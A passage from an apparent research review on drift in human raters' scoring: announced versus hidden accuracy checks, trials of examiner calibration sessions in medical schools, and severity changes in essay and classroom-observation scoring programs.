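The 5-point gap between the training score and the next day's announced check would measure inflation. The 8-point gap between announced and hidden checks would measure the loss of effort, and the 4-point drop over four weeks would measure forgetting. Taplin and Reid varied only whether the checks were announced.

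Each problem has a different remedy. Refresher sessions help people who have forgotten a rule but do little for people who know it and have stopped paying attention. Those people need frequent hidden checks. If the training score was inflated, the program should test trainees on ordinary work before relying on them. Florida's two days of practice scoring after the qualifying test served this purpose. Taplin and Reid suggested training observers well beyond the required standard, so that their accuracy would still be acceptable after it dropped.

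### Longer training and continued feedback

The drop is not inevitable. *Coding of interactions*, a later study from Oregon, followed eight people who trained for 150 hours to code young children's behavior with automated data collectors. After training, they met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases and get feedback. The study reports that hidden checks found no decline in agreement.

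Everyone in that study had both the long training and the weekly feedback, so we can't tell which helped. Experience alone does not seem to be enough. According to Taplin and Reid, Romanczyk and colleagues' observers had at least three months of training and experience and used a code with only nine categories, yet their drop was larger than in Reid's first experiment. This suggests that continued feedback matters more, although comparisons between laboratories with different codes are weak evidence.

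The size of these drops is a poor guide to other kinds of rating. Most of the observers were students in short-term jobs, and the 27 percent figure comes from a single pair. Their task was also unusually sensitive to lapses of attention. An observer who looks away for two seconds may miss a shove between two children, whereas a rater can reread an essay. The codes had up to 33 categories, and observers had to choose among them while the action continued. Kent and colleagues' 22 days were long for this research, so the experiments provide little evidence about drift over months.

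Working conditions have also changed. Taplin and Reid thought that hidden checks would be impossible in many settings, because an observer in a living room would notice a second one. Scoring software can now hide a seeded item anywhere in the queue and warn a rater within the hour. Their random checks had no consequences until the job was over, and the failure of those checks is therefore weak evidence against seeding.

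### Private versions of the code

Kent and colleagues found that observers agree best with members of their own group, which suggests that people who work together develop their own interpretation of a code. *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (Wildman, 1974) examined this further with sixteen students who learned to record nine kinds of disruptive classroom behavior, such as leaving a chair or making noise. They worked in pairs over seven one-hour sessions. Four pairs had a trainer whose ratings served as the standard, and the other four worked out the meaning of the code for themselves.

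In the sessions that followed, observers agreed with their own partners 70 percent of the time but with members of other pairs in their training group only 62 percent of the time, even though each group had discussed the categories together. Partners may also have picked up cues from each other while coding, which could raise their agreement without a shared interpretation of the categories.

Average agreement was 66 percent both with and without a trainer, but the observers with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior, and their counts varied less. Wildman had assigned students to the two groups according to their schedules, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even so, anyone looking only at agreement would have concluded that the two groups applied the code the same way. Agreement also rose during the study, from 61 percent in the first two sessions to 69 percent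 in the last two. Wildman had expected a decline and thought the observers were still learning.

Differences between groups of raters are hard to correct afterward. Wildman quotes a 1973 review by O'Leary and Kent, who found that groups whose members agreed closely with each other could still differ enough from other groups to distort an experiment's results. These differences were also unstable, so a fixed adjustment for each group would not have removed them.

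Taplin and Reid's data may contain another example. A professor trained six of their observers, and two graduate students trained six each. The professor's trainees were significantly less accurate. Taplin and Reid suspected that the professor, who had run the first experiment on drift, had somehow conveyed the expectation that accuracy would fall. But the graduate students had also written the reference codings. They had coded each segment separately, then replayed the passages on which they differed until they agreed. Their trainees may have scored higher because they learned the interpretation used in the reference codings.

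The most direct evidence of shared drift comes from an experiment in *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, in which observers again worked in pairs. Some pairs learned how well they agreed with each other and with the reference codings. Others learned only how well they agreed with each other, and a third group received no feedback.

| Feedback | Agreement within the pair | Accuracy against the reference codings |
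|---|---|---|
| Both measures | Rose | Rose |
| Agreement only | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

A calibration meeting without reference scores resembles the middle row. Raters learn where they differ from their colleagues and have a reason to close the gap, but they can't tell whether they are moving toward the standard or away from it. Teams that label AI answers are in this position when they have no agreed winner.

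Accuracy also fell in the pairs that received no feedback, so the experiment does not show that such meetings make raters less accurate. Comparing notes may have only failed to stop a decline already under way. The harm was that agreement rose while accuracy fell, which would have reassured a supervisor who had no reference codings.

A meeting also differs from this experiment in ways that could help. The observers received scores, whereas raters in a meeting explain their reasons and can return to the written guideline. In a group of ten, colleagues may correct one person's odd reading, but if that person is senior and confident, he or she may persuade the other nine to adopt it. The evidence is enough to show that higher agreement after a meeting does not prove better scoring, and to justify including some items with reference scores from outside the group. It is not enough to predict how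 far a team without such items would drift.

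## Trials of calibration sessions

The experiment with paired observers tested one part of a calibration meeting, feedback on agreement. To find out whether a whole session changes scoring, researchers have to hold one for some raters and not others, then compare the scores. Many such trials come from medical schools, where students take a practical test called an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Students move between rooms, called stations, and spend several minutes in each on a task, such as examining a person who plays a patient, while an examiner scores them.

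Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of how schools prepare examiners for these exams. Nearly all the calibration sessions used frame-of-reference training, in which raters score examples of different quality and discuss how their scores differ from the reference scores. The review therefore can't show whether this method works better than another. Thirteen studies used examples from the station the examiners were about to score, and six used more general ones.

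Some studies found better agreement or accuracy after a session, others found no change, and in several the trained examiners became stricter. Longer sessions did not reliably do better than short ones. Only one study looked at examiners' behavior as well as their scores. It reported that trained examiners were less likely to prompt students, but gave no figures. None of the 20 studies tested refresher training, although many institutions require it.

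Weak designs account for some of the confusion. In one study, 171 people attended a one-hour lecture and scored a single video, and 80 percent came close to the target score. Nobody can tell whether the lecture helped, because the study had no comparison group and no earlier scores. Thampy and colleagues did not grade the studies by quality, so counting successes and failures would mean little without a closer look at the better trials.

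### A session just before scoring

*Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. In it, 171 doctors from 12 British medical schools met online in small groups. They all scored the same two videos of students discussing asthma treatment with a patient, on a scale from 6 to 27. A panel of 11 experts had judged one performance good and the other a narrow fail.

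Before scoring these test videos, 87 of the examiners spent about 35 minutes on two benchmark videos from the same station, one excellent and one borderline. They scored each video, saw the panel's score and reasons, and discussed the differences for ten minutes. The other 84 scored the test videos first and had the session afterward.

The session did not bring the examiners' scores closer together. The median distance from the average score was 3.0 points in the trained group and 2.5 in the untrained group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a 30 percent reduction in variability, but not a much smaller one.

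Yeates and colleagues also report no effect on accuracy, but their accuracy figures include negative values, so the analysis seems to have kept the sign of each error. If so, errors in opposite directions canceled out. The result would then show that the session did not shift the average score, but not whether individual examiners' scores moved closer to the panel's.

The session did affect decisions about who should pass.

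| Examiners who failed the student | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Weak performance (the panel's verdict: fail) | 37% | 21% |
| Good performance (the panel's verdict: pass) | 11% | 6% |

Training raised the share of examiners who judged the weak performance as the panel had by a factor of 1.7, but 63 percent of the trained group still passed the student. Yeates and colleagues write that training made examiners more than twice as likely to agree with the panel, which is true of the odds but not of the share.

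The odds of failing the good performance also doubled, from 5 examiners out of 84 to 10 out of 87, although a difference based on so few examiners could be due to chance. Examiners who simply became more willing to fail people would match the panel more often on the weak performance and less often on the good one, as they do in the table. Greater severity may still be an improvement, since most untrained examiners were more lenient than the panel, but it is not good evidence that examiners had learned to tell weak students from competent ones.

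The other reported benefit was among outliers, the 60 examiners whose score for the first video they watched was more than about 3 points from the average. Their scores for the weak performance were a median of 3.0 points from the average if they had been trained and 4.7 if they had not.

That comparison was uneven. The trained examiners watched a benchmark video first, so the score that made them outliers did not count in the results. The untrained examiners watched a test video first, and its score did count. An odd score on that video was therefore likely to put an untrained examiner in the outlier group, and it also increased the group's distance from the average.

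This selection could explain much of the gap. Scores for the weak performance had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Suppose that the session had no effect, that half the untrained outliers saw the weak performance first, and that an examiner's distance from the average on one video did not predict the distance on the next. The expected medians would then be about 2.9 points for trained outliers and 4.2 for untrained ones. Some examiners are probably consistently severe or lenient, in which case selection would explain less of the gap.

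An interview study by Edwards and colleagues, summarized by Thampy and colleagues, suggests one reason such sessions have limited effects. Some of the 16 examiners adjusted their standard when they learned the panel's score, but others dismissed the score, especially if they found the reasons for it unconvincing. Examiners also paid less attention to a video when they knew its score in advance. This supports Florida's practice in essay scoring of revealing a calibration essay's reference score only after raters have scored the essay.

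### Stricter but no more accurate

The examiners in the British trial scored volunteers' videos within the hour, and nothing depended on the result. Weitz, Vinzentius and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy*, tested a session under more realistic conditions. At a German medical school, 21 physicians graded 242 third-year students on a standard head-to-toe physical examination. They watched the students in person and told them their grades face to face. (Thampy and colleagues' table has them scoring videos, but only the study's later observers did that.)

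The researchers picked 11 of the physicians at random for a 90-minute session, held four days before they began grading. The group watched four students of differing ability on video and graded each on seven aspects of the examination. Everyone read out their grades, and those with the most extreme grades had to justify them. The moderator then pointed out the faults built into each video.

To measure accuracy, three observers later graded recordings of 218 examinations, and the researchers took the middle grade as the reference score. Trained physicians' grades were no closer to this score than those of untrained physicians. Trained physicians were significantly stricter, with a median grade of 2, compared with 2+ for untrained physicians, on the German scale, where 1 is best. This brought their average closer to the observers' average but didn't make their grades for individual students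 more accurate. If a physician overrates some students and underrates others, lowering all the grades corrects some errors and makes others worse.

The reference scores in this trial were weak. Two of the three observers were fifth-year students, who agreed with each other more than with the third, a faculty member. The faculty member's grade matched the reference on only 30 percent of recordings, so a physician who graded the same way would often have counted as inaccurate. The observers had also taken the same training as the physicians, which might explain why both groups were strict.

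The session may also have taught a skill that the physicians didn't use, because they practiced with a list of seven aspects but then gave each student a single overall grade. Two physicians might agree that a student listened to the heart correctly and forgot to check the neck, but disagree about how much the omission should affect the grade.

Ten of the 11 trained physicians said they felt more secure in their judgment. The British examiners' confidence also rose slightly after their session. If a program evaluates its meetings by asking raters whether the meetings were useful, it could easily conclude that they work even if scoring has not improved.

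### How long the effects last

Researchers can show that a gain fades only if they test raters soon after a session and again later. Most trials test them only once. In 1980, Newble and colleagues had 18 examiners score videos of students performing a neurological examination of a patient's legs. Some then had no training, some had a 30-minute session, and some had a further two hours of analysis and discussion. Two months later, they scored the same videos again, and Thampy and colleagues report that training had not significantly improved agreement. The study had no earlier test after training, so it can't show whether the sessions failed from the start or worked for a few weeks.

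Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical skill assessments* measured rater agreement initially and again after a delay. The study randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they rated trainees' stitching and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect, so there was no clear gain to track over time.

The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023). Thirty-six physical therapists in Japan who had never examined students scored videos of students testing the strength of a patient's hip muscles, on 15 items worth 0 to 2 points each. Half then attended two 90-minute online sessions with feedback and group discussion, while the other half studied the rubric alone. Accuracy was the weighted kappa between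 each therapist's scores and the reference scores.

| | Before | Just after training | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Untrained | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The trained group was significantly more accurate in both later tests. But it had started slightly ahead, and the change over time did not differ significantly between the two groups as a whole (p = 0.16).

The benefit was clearer among the 25 therapists who started with a kappa below 0.6. After a month, the average kappa had risen from 0.47 to 0.68 among trained therapists and from 0.45 to 0.47 among untrained ones. This comparison was fair, unlike the comparison of outliers in the British trial, because the researchers selected both groups by the same test before any training. The 11 therapists who started with higher scores did not improve, but that group was very small.

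The choice of videos weakens the one-month result. All three videos in the test just after training were new to the therapists, but the test a month later reused two from the test before training and one from the test just after it. The trained therapists had watched the two older videos again during their sessions and discussed how to score them. The untrained therapists had also seen these videos, but without the discussion. The later test may therefore have partly measured how well the trained group remembered those students. Consistent with this, the trained group's lead over the untrained group had grown by 0.07 since the start in the test with new videos, and by 0.11 in the later test.

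Thampy and colleagues count a second study, *Correlation of rater training and reliability in performance assessment* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2013), as evidence of a gain after one month. They report a significant rise in agreement in their table but no significant improvement at one point in the text. In the study, nine dentistry teachers scored videos of two students cleaning below the gum line, took part in training, and scored the same videos again one month after the first time. Because the training took place during that month, the study does not show that a gain lasted for a month.

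Agreement among the dentistry teachers rose from 0.77 to 0.89 for one student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for the other. These figures are Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly raters rank a set of items. Lin and colleagues call all the results statistically significant, but they appear to have tested whether the teachers agreed more than they would by chance on each occasion, not whether agreement rose. This may explain the contradiction in the review. The study also had no untrained group, so seeing the same two students a second time could have produced the increase.

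Kendall's W also uses only ranks, so a teacher who scores everything one point lower than a colleague can still agree perfectly with that colleague by this measure. The same caution applies to the finding by Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus-Building Approach to Improve Inter-Rater Reliability in OSCE Evaluations*, that W rose from 0.46 to 0.73 among nutrition teachers after consensus training. Either result could occur in a group whose members still differed widely in severity.

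Without Lin's study, the review's only evidence for a gain lasting one month comes from Watari and colleagues. Weitz and colleagues describe two less encouraging trials outside the review, both on ratings of doctors in training. Cook and colleagues found no effect on agreement or accuracy one month after a session. Holmboe and colleagues tested participants eight months after a four-day course. The trained doctors were still stricter than the untrained ones, and some of their ratings covered a narrower range, but they were no better at telling different levels of skill apart. Both groups had been good at that before the course, which left little room for improvement. Training may therefore affect strictness for longer than it improves accuracy.

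A small study of patients with facial spasms hints at how raters lose a new standard. In *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), six specialists rated videos of 45 patients on five severity scales. They then agreed on simpler wording for most of the scales, practiced together on five other patients, and rated the original videos again four and a half to six months after the first round.

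Agreement rose on all five scales, in one case from 0.41 to 0.63 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Lee and colleagues concluded that no scale had improved significantly, because the confidence intervals for the two rounds overlapped. That test is strict when the same people rate the same patients twice, so it could miss a real improvement. Even if agreement did improve, the new wording could have caused it rather than the practice session. Specialists who waited longer after the session before rating again tended to go back to their earlier way of using the scales. This trend was not statistically significant, but with only six specialists, only a very strong trend would have been.

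Examiners in these trials knew that researchers would compare their scores, so the trials, like the announced checks on observers of children, mostly measured what people could do when they were trying. A calibration session's effects on ordinary work could be smaller.

Repeated training may help. Yeates and colleagues cite a trial by Kogan and colleagues in which six hours of training, spread over three months, moderately reduced differences between assessors. They suggest that the total amount of training, or its spacing, may matter more than holding a session just before scoring, but Kogan's trial did not separate amount from spacing. Essay-scoring programs recalibrate daily, and a long study of classroom observation did so every third week, but these intervals are based on custom and judgment. To test an interval, a school could train all its examiners once and then recall a random half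 for a short refresher before the next examination. If that half scored new performances more accurately, the refresher would be worth holding.

### Consistent with oneself or with others

Language testers have studied whether training makes raters more like each other or only more predictable, a question most of the medical trials leave out. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, followed 16 raters, half experienced and half new, who scored essays for UCLA's English placement test. Before and after training, they scored overlapping sets drawn from 60 essays, and Cushing Weigle estimated each rater's severity with the many-facet Rasch model.

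Before training, the new raters tended to be more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, the gap between the groups narrowed and most raters became more consistent with themselves, but significant differences in severity remained.

Cushing Weigle concluded that training did more to make scores predictable than identical. Predictability is still useful, because a program can correct for a rater who is consistently severe but not for one who scores erratically.

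All 16 raters had the training, so the study can't show that it caused the change, which practice might also have produced. According to Davis (2014), earlier studies found that essay raters become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but not necessarily with other raters. Similarly, in the study of facial spasms, some specialists rated patients as more severely affected than their colleagues did, and this pattern was weaker but still visible after consensus training.

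Differences in severity are harder to handle when each rater's severity changes over time. Lumley and McNamara (1995), in *Rater characteristics and rater bias*, studied raters for the speaking part of the Occupational English Test, which health professionals take before working in an English-speaking country. They compared raters' severity at two training sessions held 18 months apart and in a later round of live testing. Severity changed from one occasion to the next, and they concluded that the effects of a training session may not last long. They recommended a new session before each round of testing.

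The finding also applies to statistical correction. Adjusting new scores with an old estimate of a rater's severity can make them worse, so a program has to estimate severity again each time, using new work scored by more than one rater.

### Should raters converge?

McNamara (1996) concluded in *Measuring Second Language Performance* that training can remove extreme differences between raters, but that trying to make all raters equally severe will fail and may not be desirable. He argued that programs should train each rater to be self-consistent and use a statistical model to adjust scores for the remaining differences in severity.

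Medical schools have tried a correction of this kind. In an earlier study, Yeates and co-workers had groups of examiners who had seen different students also score the same videos, so that the groups could be compared. For students of equal ability, the groups' average scores ranged from 18.6 to 20.5 out of 27. Correcting for this changed the pass/fail result for up to 16 percent of students, depending on the pass mark.

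The practical effect varies a great deal. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* describes another examination, in which the correction moved more than a quarter of the students up or down the ranking by at least 10 percentile points but changed only one student's pass or fail result. A correction probably matters most where many students are close to the pass mark.

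Correcting for severity also cannot resolve disagreements about what matters, no matter how much overlap there is. If one examiner values a warm manner and another values a complete list of questions, they may rank the same two students in opposite orders, and the correction changes neither ranking. People who choose the better of two AI answers disagree in the same way.

Tavares (2026), in *‘Ritualistic’ examiner training and calibration*, questions whether programs should try to remove such differences. The commentary responds to the review by Thampy and colleagues, who warned that calibration could become a ritual that schools perform because others expect it. Tavares argues that examiners notice different things, interpret the same behavior differently and weigh it in light of their own experience. Calibration treats this variation as error, which makes sense only if there is a true score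 for examiners to find. If a program values examiners' interpretations as part of the assessment, making them think alike could remove useful information.

Tavares would still prepare examiners, but the goal would be "readiness." Examiners would learn what the assessment is for, what kinds of evidence matter, how the school will use their scores, and which habits and social biases affect their own judgments. Much of this would improve an ordinary calibration meeting. But the commentary gives no results to show that this preparation leads to better decisions, and readiness is harder to check than agreement or accuracy.

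The main argument for convergence is fairness to students. A student usually meets only one examiner at each station, so examiners' differing views do not combine into a fuller picture of the performance. If one examiner would pass a performance and another would fail it, the student's result depends on which examiner they are assigned. Combining scores from several stations partly evens out these differences, but some schools also require students to pass a certain number of stations, so a single harsh or lenient decision can determine whether a student passes overall. Yeates and colleagues add that examiners who give weak students the benefit of the doubt may put patients at risk.

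The trials produced little convergence, but this only partly supports Tavares, who suspects that convergence is neither possible nor sustainable. A 35-minute session that leaves scores as scattered as before is evidence against such short sessions, but Kogan and colleagues' longer program reduced the differences. A failed attempt also doesn't show that the differences were valuable. Some may reflect professional insight, and others may come from inattention, haste or a misread rubric.

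A stronger objection to convergence is that the experts who set the standard may disagree about it. In the British trial, the expert panel's scores for the weak performance ranged from 10 to 21, even after the experts had discussed it and revised their scores. Their average of 15 became the reference score. Averaging reduces random error, but it does not settle a disagreement over what a good consultation looks like. A program can still ask every examiner to apply that standard so that all students face the same one, but it should then describe the standard as an agreed rule, not as the true quality of each performance.

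Tasks also differ in how much legitimate disagreement they allow. Thampy and colleagues suggest that examiners may agree more easily when scoring physical examinations, which have fairly explicit steps, than when scoring conversations with patients, where several approaches can be good. They cite a study by Koo and colleagues in which training improved accuracy at a physical examination station but not at communication stations. The German trial, however, used a highly standardized physical examination and still found no gain. Explicit steps may help examiners agree on what a student did but not on what grade it deserves.

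## Drift in scoring programs that ran for days to years

Unlike trials of calibration sessions, scoring programs produce thousands of ordinary scores that the same people give day after day, sometimes for years. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, describes two ways such scores can become unstable. Raters can move away from the shared criteria during a single scoring session, or they can apply the criteria differently from one session to another, such as in successive years. Scores may therefore drift within each year's session and still look stable from year to year if new training returns the raters to the original standard each time.

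### Two years of classroom observation

The largest drift in these records appears in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (2015), in which Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey analyzed the scores that 12 raters gave 458 middle school teachers over two years. The raters used a version of the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which rates interactions between teachers and students from 1 to 7. They judged qualities such as the warmth of the classroom and how well the teacher noticed that students were struggling. They scored some lessons live and others from video.

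During live scoring, the average overall score fell by about 0.9 points by around day 100. During video scoring, it fell by a further 0.28 points over 352 days. The early decline was about 0.009 points a day, roughly 11 times the later rate, so the drift slowed sharply but continued. If two teachers taught equally well, a district would have rated the one observed on day 100 almost a full point lower than the one observed in the first week.

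In addition to their shared drift, the raters grew further apart in severity over the two years they worked together.

The scores drifted even though the raters did calibration exercises every third week. On these exercises they matched the reference score 34 percent of the time and came within one point 82 percent of the time. Both figures are roughly what we would see if scores varied around the reference with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A typical error on one lesson was thus slightly larger than the whole early drift, though such errors largely cancel out in an average.

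When a rater scores a lesson live, the date of the lesson is also the date of the score, so a falling average could mean stricter raters or worse teaching. Video breaks this link, because a rater can watch an October lesson in June or in the following December. Imagine that comparable groups of recorded lessons received these average scores:

| | Scored in June | Scored in December |
|---|---|---|
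| Lessons taught in October | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Lessons taught in April | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The April and October lessons both score 0.2 points lower in December than on the earlier scoring date. The recordings didn't change, so the raters must have become stricter. On both scoring dates, the April lessons score 0.1 points higher than the October ones, and this difference is the change in teaching.

Casabianca and colleagues make this comparison across all dates at once with a model that extends a generalizability study, a standard method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources, such as teachers, lessons and raters. They added one trend for the date of the lesson and another for the date of scoring, and let each rater's severity vary over time around the team's trend. The recordings also help to interpret the live scores. If the earliest lessons look no better than later ones on video,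 better teaching can't explain why they scored higher live. The method would fail if raters watched the recordings in the order the lessons took place, because the lesson and scoring dates would then rise together, as they do in live scoring.

The trends in teaching were small, so most of the fall came from the raters. However, lasting differences between raters and raters' errors on particular lessons each accounted for more of the variation in individual scores than the trends over time did.

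The study is weaker evidence about calibration than about drift. The project sometimes omitted the feedback that should have followed a calibration exercise, and it did not require raters to reach a minimum accuracy. Raters also rotated among several observation protocols, so they may have forgotten details of CLASS in between or carried over criteria from another protocol. No group of raters worked without the exercises, so the drift might have been larger without them. The study does show that raters can keep drifting when a program holds regular calibration exercises but does not enforce a minimum accuracy.

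A falling average also doesn't show whether scores became less accurate. If the raters were too lenient at first, becoming stricter would have brought their scores closer to the reference scores. Early and late scores are not comparable in either case, but a program should rescore the early lessons if its raters started out too lenient and the late ones if they became too strict.

### New raters' first weeks

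The steep fall in the first 100 days suggests that new raters start out lenient and then become stricter. *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?* (2010) reports that novices tended to be more lenient than experienced raters, which fits this pattern. Novices also gave more weight to a writer's argument, while experienced raters gave more weight to correct language and more often mentioned criteria that were not in the rating scale. Adding criteria could plausibly cause drift, because it can change the standard a rater applies even if the rater understands the guideline correctly. But the study compared different people at one point in time, so the difference in leniency may have arisen because lenient raters were more likely to leave the job.

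Cushing Weigle found the opposite at UCLA, where new essay raters started out more severe. New raters therefore don't share one bias that a program could correct in advance. Whether they start out severe or lenient probably depends on their previous experience, what they expect of students, and which examples they saw in training.

Some new raters' scoring hardly shifts early on. Davis had experienced teachers score responses to a language test before they had received training or seen the rubric, with only example responses to guide them. Their severity and consistency were already typical of working raters. Training then raised their agreement with each other and with the reference scores, but the experience they gained afterward had little effect on their scoring. In *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) found that scores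 from newly trained raters and 16 experts had similar averages, spread and reliability.

Other new raters need longer. *The Development and Maintenance of Rating Quality in Performance Writing Assessment* (Lim, 2011) followed new and experienced raters of an English proficiency test through three periods of a year or more. New raters who began out of line with the others generally improved quickly with practice on the job, and raters then maintained their quality rather than drifting.

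However, raters may not improve steadily. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2022) followed 30 novices through four rounds of a semester-long certification program for a university's English placement test. Their agreement, consistency and severity changed nonlinearly, in three stages, and the study compares the process to learning a language. It discusses the results as U-shaped learning, in which learners do well, get worse and then recover. A program that checked its new raters only twice could mistake the dip for lasting drift, or take good early results as a sign that training was complete.

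This makes drift harder to measure. Analysts who start measuring on a team's first day will capture learning as well as any later loss of the standard, but if they wait until the team has had several weeks of practice, they may miss the largest change.

### State tests that stayed stable

Large testing programs report much smaller changes. In *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) examined three administrations, from 2016 to 2018, of a test that several American states shared. They compared raters' scores with reference scores on seeded items, then estimated how changes in raters' severity would have affected students' results.

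Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while raters became slightly more severe on short answers in English. On essays, raters became slightly more severe on some traits of writing and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' reported scores was less than one point. Those scores covered ranges of 432 to 582 points, so the drift was less than 0.25 percent of the range. By comparison, the early drift among the CLASS raters was 15 percent of the range of their 1-to-7 scale.

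These percentages measure different things. A student's reported score combines many questions, and raters score only some of them. If hand-scored questions supply a fifth of the points, and raters become stricter on all of them by 5 percent of the scale, the total falls by 1 percent of its range. Opposite changes also cancel out, for example if raters become stricter on short answers and more lenient on essays. A school that looked at students' writing scores separately could therefore see a shift that doesn't appear in the total.

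Dilution doesn't explain the whole gap, though. On the same assumption, a drift as large as the CLASS raters' would have moved the total by 3 percent of its range, or 13 to 17 points, which Palermo and colleagues would have noticed.

All three authors worked for Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company that benefits from evidence that its kind of scoring is stable. The article appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, and company employees can use monitoring records that outsiders rarely see. But an independent team is freer to publish an unfavorable result, so a replication by one would be valuable.

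In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, Palermo (2022) also looked at change within a single season, analyzing 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to seeded items in spring 2017. The test covered students in 11 states and territories. Seeded items made up 5 percent of the responses, and raters could not easily pick them out. The analysis left out essays and concentrated on shorter answers scored 0, 1 or 2. Palermo works for the same company and declares this in the article.

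On average, raters were 0.15 points away from the reference score, equivalent to being one point off on about one answer in seven. This error did not change meaningfully over time. The estimated trend was close to zero, and even at the edge of its margin of error, the average error would change by less than 0.0005 points a day, or 0.015 points a month.

Individual raters varied from day to day and from answer to answer, but lasting differences between raters explained only about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy, and differences between teams explained less than 1 percent. The answers explained 22 percent, because some were much harder to score than others. Most of the remaining variation had no identified cause. A supervisor who sees a rater's accuracy drop one day should check which answers the rater received before concluding that the rater has drifted.

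Palermo's study measured the size of raters' errors but not their direction, so raters whose errors had once gone both ways could have become uniformly strict without changing the result. Stable accuracy therefore makes a large shared drift unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The three-year study did measure direction, and it found small shifts.

### Individual raters from day to day and year to year

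Individual raters can change in severity even when the team as a whole is stable. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied 16 raters who scored the writing of 8,285 elementary school students over seven rating days. According to Park, they fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately for each day and found that raters differed in severity from one another and that individual raters' severity changed over time. At the end, raters rescored the performances from the first day, so a change in the students' work could not explain the result. For 10 of the 16 raters, severity differed significantly between the first and last days.

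A statistically significant change in severity can still be small. If two people read each performance, every rater scored about 150 performances a day. With random error of 0.7 points per score, a change of about 0.16 points in a rater's average between two days would be significant. Ten significant changes in a week show that severity is not a fixed trait, but not that students received badly wrong scores.

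Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, reached a similar conclusion about a much larger operation, England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant drift in the team as a whole, but individual raters' severity was unstable. Novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways over time. The work grew out of a question from the National Assessment Agency, which commissioned a Bristol University report, *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked*, on the same test. The data came from existing quality assurance records rather than from a designed experiment. Palermo notes that raters in this research knew they were being monitored, so the results resemble those of an announced check and may understate how much ordinary scoring changed.

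Feedback has not reliably prevented changes in individual raters' severity. Park describes a study by Wilson and Case (2000) that estimated severity every half day and reported the results to raters. Their severity still changed significantly between periods, and some responded to the feedback more than others. In *Real-Time Feedback on Rater Drift in Constructed-Response Items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) tracked severity over five successive periods of essay scoring and gave the estimates to table leaders, who interpreted them and passed them on to their raters.

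This time, raters moved toward the average, as a supervisor would hope. But the planned comparison with a control condition did not show that feedback caused the change. Hoskens and Wilson suspected contamination among the table leaders, which could happen if leaders in the control condition learned about the feedback or changed their own methods. Movement toward the average can also be partly due to chance. A rater who looks exceptionally strict in one period may look that way because of a few essays, and will probably look less strict in the next. Real convergence would narrow the spread across the whole team.

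Expert raters can drift too. Park cites a 1991 study by Myford in which people rated dramatic performances over a month. Their severity changed significantly, whatever their level of expertise.

This instability limits how programs can correct a measured bias. British examination boards have long used scaling, in which they add or subtract marks to bring a consistently harsh or lenient examiner into line with a senior one. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners in tackling the size of marking errors* (2009) points out that scaling conflicts with feedback. If an examiner responds to feedback halfway through the work, a single correction no longer fits all their marks. The program would have to record when the examiner received the feedback and estimate severity before and after it.

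In a study of a clinical skills examination, which Park reviews, Harik and colleagues (2009) found that correcting for each rater's severity improved scores when the severity estimate was no more than a month or two old. After five or six months, the correction was useless or even harmful. Few other findings put a time limit on calibration data. This one concerns a statistical correction, however, and does not show that raters need a meeting every two months.

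Over longer periods, how stable a rater is depends partly on how stable the group is. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) examined a national English writing examination from 2002 to 2014. A rater's severity and consistency in one year were poor predictors of the next year's, and they became less predictive as the group's membership changed. The group's characteristics became more stable when the examination kept most of its raters, but a large intake of new raters disrupted them again.

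The likely reason is that severity is measured relative to the other raters. If half of a team leaves and lenient newcomers replace them, a rater who hasn't changed will look stricter than before. Newcomers may also change how the remaining raters score. Fixed reference scores or rescored papers make it possible to distinguish this real change from the apparent one. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide test in which the first year's papers were rescored to account for changes in rater severity before both years' scores were placed on one scale.

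Lamprianou and co-authors studied 18 raters of a high-stakes English examination and found that those who had disengaged from the community of raters were more likely to give unreliable ratings, regardless of experience. Regular meetings might therefore help, but it may also be that careless raters are the ones who stop attending, in which case requiring attendance would not necessarily improve their ratings.

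### The drift rates side by side

The studies use different scales and measures, so no single rate of drift can summarize them. A few report the size of a shift in points, but most report only whether individual raters' scoring changed more than chance would explain.

| Study | Raters and time span | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Casabianca and colleagues, live scoring | 12 raters, about the first 100 days | Average fell 0.9 points on a 7-point scale |
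| Casabianca and colleagues, video scoring | 12 raters, 352 days | Average fell another 0.28 points, and raters moved further apart |
| Palermo and colleagues | Three administrations, 2016 to 2018 | Less than 1 point on reported scores with ranges of 432 to 582 points |
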